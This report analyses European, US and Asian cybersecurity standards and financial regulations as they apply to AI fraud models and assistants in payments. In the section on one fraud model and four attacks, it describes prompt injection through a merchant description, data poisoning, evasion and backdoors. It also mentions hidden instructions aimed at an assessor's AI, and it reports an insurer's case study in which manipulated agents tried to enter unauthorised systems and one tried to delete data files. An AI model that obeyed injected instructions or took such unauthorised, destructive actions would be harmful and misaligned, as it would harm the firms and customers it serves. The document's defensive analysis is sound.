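ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a European standard for AI cybersecurity, on 8 December 2025. It builds on British and American government guidelines and a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a fraud-detection model built from decision trees.

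Each provision uses either "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. The difference matters most in these areas:

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the model | Ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | Cover specific attacks, such as data poisoning, when modelling threats |
| Data | Check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model in response to feedback | Analyse logs for signs of poisoning |
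| Suppliers | Assess the risks of external components, and "re-run evaluations on released models" before using them | Ensure that external providers follow the standard |
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent testers, and test major updates as if they were new models |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

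A bank that buys a model and retrains it counts as both a developer and a system operator, so it has the duties of each. The recommendation on recovery is more important than its wording suggests, because a recovery plan is of little use without a clean earlier version of the model to restore.

The standard is voluntary for companies, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation. A bank can still require a supplier to follow the standard by writing it into their contract.

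CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are developing standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. These could carry more legal weight because, once the European Commission formally cites such a standard, EU law presumes that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. The international bodies ISO and IEC have worked on ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI but sets no requirements that a firm could certify against. ISO/IEC 27090 and the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard were both still drafts in 2025.

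### When an AI system can see card numbers

PCI DSS comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded. The networks and acquirers make the standard binding through their contracts. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, covers systems that store, process or transmit card data or could affect its security. If a fraud model receives full card numbers, the standard covers the server that runs the model and everywhere those numbers are copied, including training sets and logs.

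Suppose a payment processor sends customers' disputes, complete with card numbers, to a language model hosted by another company. Under PCI DSS:

- The processor must make stored card numbers unreadable, for example by encrypting them. This includes numbers in saved prompts and answers.
- It must not keep the card's security code after authorisation, even in encrypted form. A customer may type the code into a complaint, so the processor has to look for it and remove it.
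- It must hide most of the card number when the assistant displays it, except from staff who need to see the rest.
- It must have a written agreement with the model's host, which is now a service provider under the standard, and check the host's compliance at least once a year.
- If it uses real card numbers to develop or test the assistant, it must protect that environment like its live systems.

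Tokenisation avoids much of this work by replacing each card number with a stand-in. If the same card always gets the same token, a fraud model can still count the card's recent payments. Very Good Security, which sells tokenisation, advises firms to expose card data to AI models only as tokens. This is stricter than PCI DSS, which lets authorised systems process full card numbers if they have the required protections. But it is good advice for language models, because they can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, and a developer cannot simply delete one card number from a model's weights.

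PCI DSS may largely not apply to a fraud model that receives only tokens, even though the model decides which payments go through. If an attacker poisoned the model so that it approved every payment to a fake merchant, the processor could still be fully compliant, because no card data would have leaked.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (Jamieson, 2025) offers "high-level principles to consider when developing and deploying AI systems", grouped by what should not, should and may be done. The principles add no new obligations. Implementers must still meet PCI DSS and can use the principles to decide how.

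The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) covers the use of AI by the assessors who check compliance. The council's *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments* explains that assessors can use AI to review documents and draft reports. A dishonest firm could attack an assessor's AI by hiding instructions in the documents it submits.

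### One fraud model and four attacks

Suppose a payment processor retrains its fraud model every Sunday. One of the model's inputs is the type of goods each shop sells, such as electronics or groceries. A language model bought from a vendor assigns this category based on the shop's description of itself.

Like any fraud model, this one is vulnerable to evasion and data poisoning. The language model adds two more risks. A fake merchant could use prompt injection, writing a description that instructs the model to classify the merchant as low-risk. Someone could also plant a backdoor in the model before the vendor delivers it.

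The table compares what each document offers against the four attacks. The NIST column refers to the January outline.

| Attack | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's predictive AI overlay | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Requires the system to withstand attacks, but sets no test or pass mark | Firm sets its own quality metrics and monitors for evasion | Nothing specific |
| Data poisoning | Requires data checks, repeated when the model learns from feedback | Limits access to training data and monitors for poisoning | Protects stored card data, but not the accuracy of fraud labels |
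| Prompt injection | General advice only: clean inputs and limit permissions | General advice only: check inputs for system commands | General advice only: guard custom software against injection flaws |
| Supplier tampering | Requires a risk assessment and new evaluations, and requires developers to publish hashes of model components | Includes vendors' products in threat modelling, and proposes controls on origin and authenticity | Requires an inventory of third-party software components and oversight of service providers |

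Supplier tampering has the most specific requirements, but hashes and evaluations would probably still miss a backdoor planted before the vendor published the model.

The requirements on prompt injection are the weakest. ETSI names indirect prompt injection as a risk in its introduction, but no provision mentions it. NIST's outline compares checking inputs for commands to detecting attacks on databases. Such checks could help with a conventional program, but a sham shop can phrase its instruction as an ordinary sentence. The planned NIST overlays on generative AI and agents may deal with this better. In the meantime, the processor could restrict the language model to a fixed list of categories and compare its choice with the category the shop gave when it registered to take cards. An injected instruction could then do little more than make the model choose the wrong category.

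How well these standards protect against data poisoning depends largely on whether a model retrained each week counts as new. ETSI recommends new security tests after a "major" update but does not define the word. In its outline, NIST similarly calls for vulnerability scans after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline. A processor that retrains every Sunday could reasonably treat each update as routine, so a thief who shifted the model a little every week might never trigger a full evaluation. Hiring independent testers 52 times a year would be impractical. A better arrangement would be a short automated test every week and a full one every few months, with each new model compared to both the previous week's model and the one from the last full test.

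### Process and measured robustness

The main criticism of these standards is that they prescribe processes but seldom require a measurable level of robustness. A processor could train its staff, document its data, assess its vendors and keep complete logs, yet still run a fraud model that a persistent attacker can evade almost every time, as happened with the neural network in the FRAUD-RLA experiment. Tests of liveness systems, by contrast, report the share of attacks that succeed.

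Writing a numerical requirement would be easy. To show with 95% confidence that no more than a share r of attacks succeed, a system could stop n randomly chosen attacks in a row, where

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 299 attacks for r = 1% and 2,995 for r = 0.1%. A computer could run either test after each retraining.

A 1% limit on missed frauds would be unrealistic for most fraud models, which miss far more than 1% of ordinary frauds. Limiting how much an attack can increase missed frauds would make more sense. A standard would also have to limit false alarms, or a firm could pass by blocking nearly every payment.

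One argument for the present approach is that there is no agreed test for a standard to require. In FraudBench, the same attack on the same model could look harmless or serious, depending on the test's rules. If a standard let firms choose the rules, they would have an incentive to pick those that made their models look strongest. If it fixed the attacks in advance, developers could train their models against those attacks and leave them exposed to others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in most of the published prompt injection defences they examined.

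In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a supplier earned once and never renewed, but it does not justify avoiding measurement, which continuous monitoring requires.

Because there is no agreed test, standards can reasonably omit a universal pass mark, but they should still include numbers. NIST's outline comes closest to a workable compromise. It suggests metrics that serve as "benchmarks for resilience against known attack types", and organisations are not expected to deploy a model that falls short of them. Its weakness is that each organisation chooses its own metrics and could set the benchmarks very low.

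A standard could require a firm to record and disclose which attack it used in testing, which fields the attacker could change, how many attempts the attacker had and how many succeeded. An acquirer or a customer bank could then see whether a good result came from a strong model or a weak test. ETSI's companion document on assessing whether systems meet its provisions, TS 104 216, would be a natural place for this requirement.

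The processor in the example could start testing without waiting for a standard. Each Sunday, it could run the same 1,000 simulated frauds against the old and new models, changing only the fields that a thief controls. If 120 got past the old model and 190 got past the new one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the processor should keep the old model running while it investigates.

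## Rules for financial firms and infrastructure operators

A technical standard binds a payment firm only if a law or contract requires the firm to follow it. Most laws on financial technology do not mention attacks on AI. The European Union's AI Act does, in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against:

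- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components such as downloaded weights;
- evasion, for which the Act also uses the term "adversarial examples"; and
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information from a model.

This list covers most of the attacks researchers have tried on fraud models, but most AI used in payments is not high-risk under the Act.

### What the AI Act leaves out

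Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Critical digital infrastructure covers cloud services, data centres and telecoms networks. EU law lists banking as a separate sector, so a bank's payment system does not count as critical digital infrastructure.

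Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the term further. Under the amendment, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance do not qualify.

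| AI component | Does Article 15 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | No | No high-risk category covers it |
| Credit-scoring model for individuals | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Selfie check against an identity document | No | Annex III excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
| Bank assistant or shopping agent | Usually no | Annex III has no category for either |
| Bot filter or intrusion detector | No, if used only for cybersecurity | Recital 55 excludes it |
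| Fire-alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes | Recital 55 gives it as an example |
| Cooling controller meant only to save electricity | Probably not | The 2026 amendment excludes optimisation |

Article 15 therefore does not cover many of the systems that criminals have most reason to attack. The Act classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, whereas a missed fraud usually costs money. Exempting fraud detection also lets banks update their models quickly. But the exemption can mean that Article 15 applies to only some uses of a model. Revolut's PRAGMA models, for example, support both credit scoring and fraud detection. Article 15 would apply only to credit scoring, even if both uses relied on the same weights.

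The infrastructure rule has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the provider's stated purpose rather than the damage an attacker could do. An attacker who feeds false temperatures to a cooling controller can overheat the servers even if the provider sold the controller as a way to save electricity.

Even the systems that Article 15 covers have more time to comply. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

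Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that retrains its credit model every month could argue that the design stays the same, even though the weights change each time.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, protect them from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties cover the language model inside a bank's assistant, but not the way the bank connects it to customers' accounts. The more serious mistake in the Grok and Bankr theft was in that kind of connection.

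### What DORA requires instead

The main EU law for a bank's fraud model is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, payment firms and most other financial companies, and it treats AI like any other information and communication technology (ICT).

Firms must report major ICT incidents. An incident counts as major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or passes at least two of a set of thresholds. These include more than 10% of the service's customers affected, more than two hours of downtime, and costs above €100,000.

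Suppose a faulty feature file crashes a bank's fraud model, and 15% of customers cannot pay for three hours. The share of customers affected and the length of the outage each pass a threshold for a major incident. If the bank classifies the incident as major at noon, it must normally send a first report by 4 p.m. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month after that.

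Suppose a thief learns to evade the model and takes €150,000 from 30 customers over two months. The loss passes the cost threshold, but the bank would probably not have to report a major incident, because payments keep working and nobody has broken into its systems. The thefts would appear in the fraud statistics that payment firms send to regulators, but the statistics would not show that someone had found a weakness in a particular model. Data poisoning by unreported thefts could go unnoticed in the same way.

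DORA's testing rules leave a similar gap. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Firms selected by regulators must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers against live systems. The testers could try to evade the fraud model, but DORA does not require them to.

The Financial Stability Board sees potential in adding AI scenarios to these exercises, but says the ethical, legal and practical questions need more work. One practical problem is that test payments sent to a live fraud model could enter its training data, so the bank would have to label them and remove them afterwards.

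DORA is stronger on suppliers. Each firm must keep a register of its ICT contracts. For critical functions, the contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for ending the contract. Suppliers deserve this attention because third parties caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual report on DORA incidents, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

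DORA does not cover most infrastructure operators outside finance. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many power, telecom, cloud and content delivery companies to manage cyber risks. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. Like DORA, NIS2 has no separate test for AI.

### Which suppliers regulators oversee directly

European authorities used the supplier registers to identify the providers that matter most to the financial system, as HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19. Britain designated its first four in 2026.

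| Type of provider | Designated in the EU | Designated in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud providers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres and telecoms | Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, LSEG, FIS | None |
| Other software and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
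| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare, although 69% of respondents to the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. Regulators can still oversee some AI through the cloud companies, since Google and Microsoft both sell access to models.

The gap for AI developers may close. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision through DORA, according to *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026). *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports that supervisors expect direct supervision.

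A designated provider must appoint a legal entity to deal with the European authorities and pay annual fees, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The authorities can inspect the provider, demand information and impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate with an investigation. They can also recommend changes, but their recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using a provider, though firms would struggle to comply if the provider were a cloud company that ran half the market's systems.

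*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will gain over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. An American AI developer would raise the same problem if the staff and computers that produce its models were outside Europe.

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect for the first four designated providers on 13 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links the designations to a large cloud outage in October 2025 and a parliamentary report on AI in finance in January 2026. The Treasury chooses the providers, and Linklaters expects it to add more over time (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

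Providers designated under the UK critical third parties regime must follow six broad rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Their duties include resilience tests and regular self-assessments, according to Tech Monitor. They must also communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents.

Oversight of critical third parties covers only the resilience of their services to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. That clearly includes an outage that stops a hosted fraud model, but may not include an attack that manipulates the model's answers while it stays online. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

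Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported that British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these companies. Cooperation could spare providers some duplicate work, since all four on the British list are also on the European one.

### The American approach

American banking regulators rely more on guidance. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency explained how banks should manage model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. They asked banks to keep monitoring each model in use and to have someone independent of its developers challenge its design and results. The same principles applied to models that banks bought.

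This approach suits fraud models because an independent reviewer can ask whether an error rate measured on past fraud would still hold if thieves changed their methods. However, the 2011 document did not call for tests against deliberate attacks. Guidance is also easier for regulators to replace than a law, so a bank has to keep checking which version is current.

Guidance from 2023 covers relationships with third parties, from choosing a supplier to ending the contract. The Financial Stability Board cites it as a foundation for managing AI suppliers.

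Some U.S. rules are binding, including one that requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. American regulators can examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks but, unlike European regulators, they have no public list of critical cloud providers.

The Federal Reserve may demand less of firms that use AI for simpler tasks. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, has called for lighter oversight of low-risk AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). That could give examiners more time for systems that make payments. But it is hard to decide which uses are low-risk, because an assistant that only displays transactions can still deliver a phishing message, as the test at Bunq showed.

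### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore has some of the strictest general requirements. A bank must tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore about a serious technology incident within an hour of discovering it, and normally explain the cause within 14 days. No critical system may have more than four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. A bank whose payments stopped for 25 minutes a month because its fraud model failed would break this rule, because the outages would total five hours a year.

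In November 2025, the authority also proposed guidelines specific to AI. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

In 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority advised banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI that serves customers. An attacker could wait until this human review ends.

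### International proposals for AI

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary and that the revisions added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third parties. In one case study, a life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

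Most of the practices concern governance and the management of each AI system. The last two bear most directly on attacks.

Under Practice 11, firms should include AI in their cyber-risk management. The June consultation recommends giving agents the least access they need, adjusting that access as circumstances change, and recording which tools they use. An agent that starts querying databases it does not need may be under an attacker's control. Firms should also test their AI against attacks such as prompt injection, and share information about incidents and near misses.

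The consultation cites a British library of test scenarios as an example. In one 2026 scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts, and then steal data and make unauthorised payments. The scenario would test how the firm responds to an attacker who uses AI, but not necessarily how it responds to an attack on its own fraud model.

Under Practice 12, which covers AI suppliers, firms should record which providers they depend on, including those further up the supply chain. For important uses, they should have a plan for switching to another provider or continuing the work manually. A firm might also ask a provider how it has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. The Financial Stability Board warns that the standard documents describing a model may lack the information a bank needs to integrate it safely.

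The FSB's sound practices were not written for the risks of frontier models, although some would help, as Orrick (2026) notes. But *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) predicts that they will influence supervisors. If they do, an examiner could ask a bank to explain why it has not followed a practice, even though no law requires it.

The September 2025 statement from the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) is weaker still because it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". It offers questions, such as whether a firm vets its data sources and whether its incident plans cover attacks on AI. Its list of such attacks includes data poisoning, data leaks and prompt injection but omits evasion, the most direct threat to a fraud model.

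The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) is more specific about payments. It recommends that an employee confirm the operation when a firm uses AI in a critical process with high security risks, such as payment transactions. Firms should also write their own threat models, and the deputy head for information security should be responsible for this work. For purchased AI, the central bank considers a model more trustworthy if it is part of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

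Having an employee confirm the action makes sense when AI prepares a large transfer or changes a payee, but it cannot work for ordinary card payments, which leave no time for human review.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Binding? | Incident reports | Testing | Access to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Before release | Written agreements with component suppliers |
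| DORA | Yes | Major incidents, usually within 4 hours of classification | Yearly, plus live attack exercises at selected firms | Inspection rights and oversight of 19 providers |
| UK regime for critical providers | Yes | Providers report major incidents | Providers test resilience | Oversight of 4 providers |
| US banking rules and guidance | Partly | Within 36 hours | Guidance asks for independent review of models | Regulators can examine many outside services |
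| Singapore's technology rules | Yes | Within 1 hour | Yearly recovery tests | Audit rights in outsourcing contracts |
| Financial Stability Board practices | No | Voluntary information sharing | AI attack scenarios | Contract rights, pooled audits and exit plans |
| G7 statement | No | Asks whether incident plans cover AI | None set | Warns of dependence on a few providers |
| Bank of Russia recommendations | No | None announced | Firms write their own threat models | Favours vendors with bug bounties |

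The documents that cover attacks on AI in the most detail have the least legal force. The AI Act is an exception, but it exempts fraud models. The binding rules on incidents and testing mostly apply to AI in the same way as to other software.

### Should AI have its own rules?

The Financial Stability Board says that it and other international bodies favour technology-neutral approaches. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, points out that its members have long used AI. It supports the sound practices as a response to new or significant risks. Banks already have staff and procedures for managing models and suppliers, and separate AI rules could duplicate that work.

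Recent incidents give this position some support. The thieves at Binance relied mostly on malware and stolen credentials, the LiteLLM attackers used stolen tokens, and an ordinary database change set off the Cloudflare outage. General rules on access, suppliers and software changes address all of these. AI-specific laws also depend on definitions that are hard to get right. The EU rewrote its definition of a safety component before the high-risk rules had begun to apply.

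Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, agrees that the sound practices are clear but sees a gap in "enforceability and specificity". A bank could adopt all 12 practices on paper without ever testing whether its fraud model can be evaded. Technology-neutral rules written for intrusions and outages do not solve this problem, because evasion and slow data poisoning can happen without either.

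The case for neutral rules is therefore strongest for suppliers and outages, and weakest for testing and incident reports. Regulators could fill the gaps in those last two areas without a separate AI law. They could require banks to attack their own fraud models every year, changing only the inputs a thief could change. They could also require a confidential report when losses above a set amount appear to come from someone who has learned to evade a model. Banks would sometimes struggle to tell this from ordinary missed fraud, so reasonable suspicion would need to be enough for a report.
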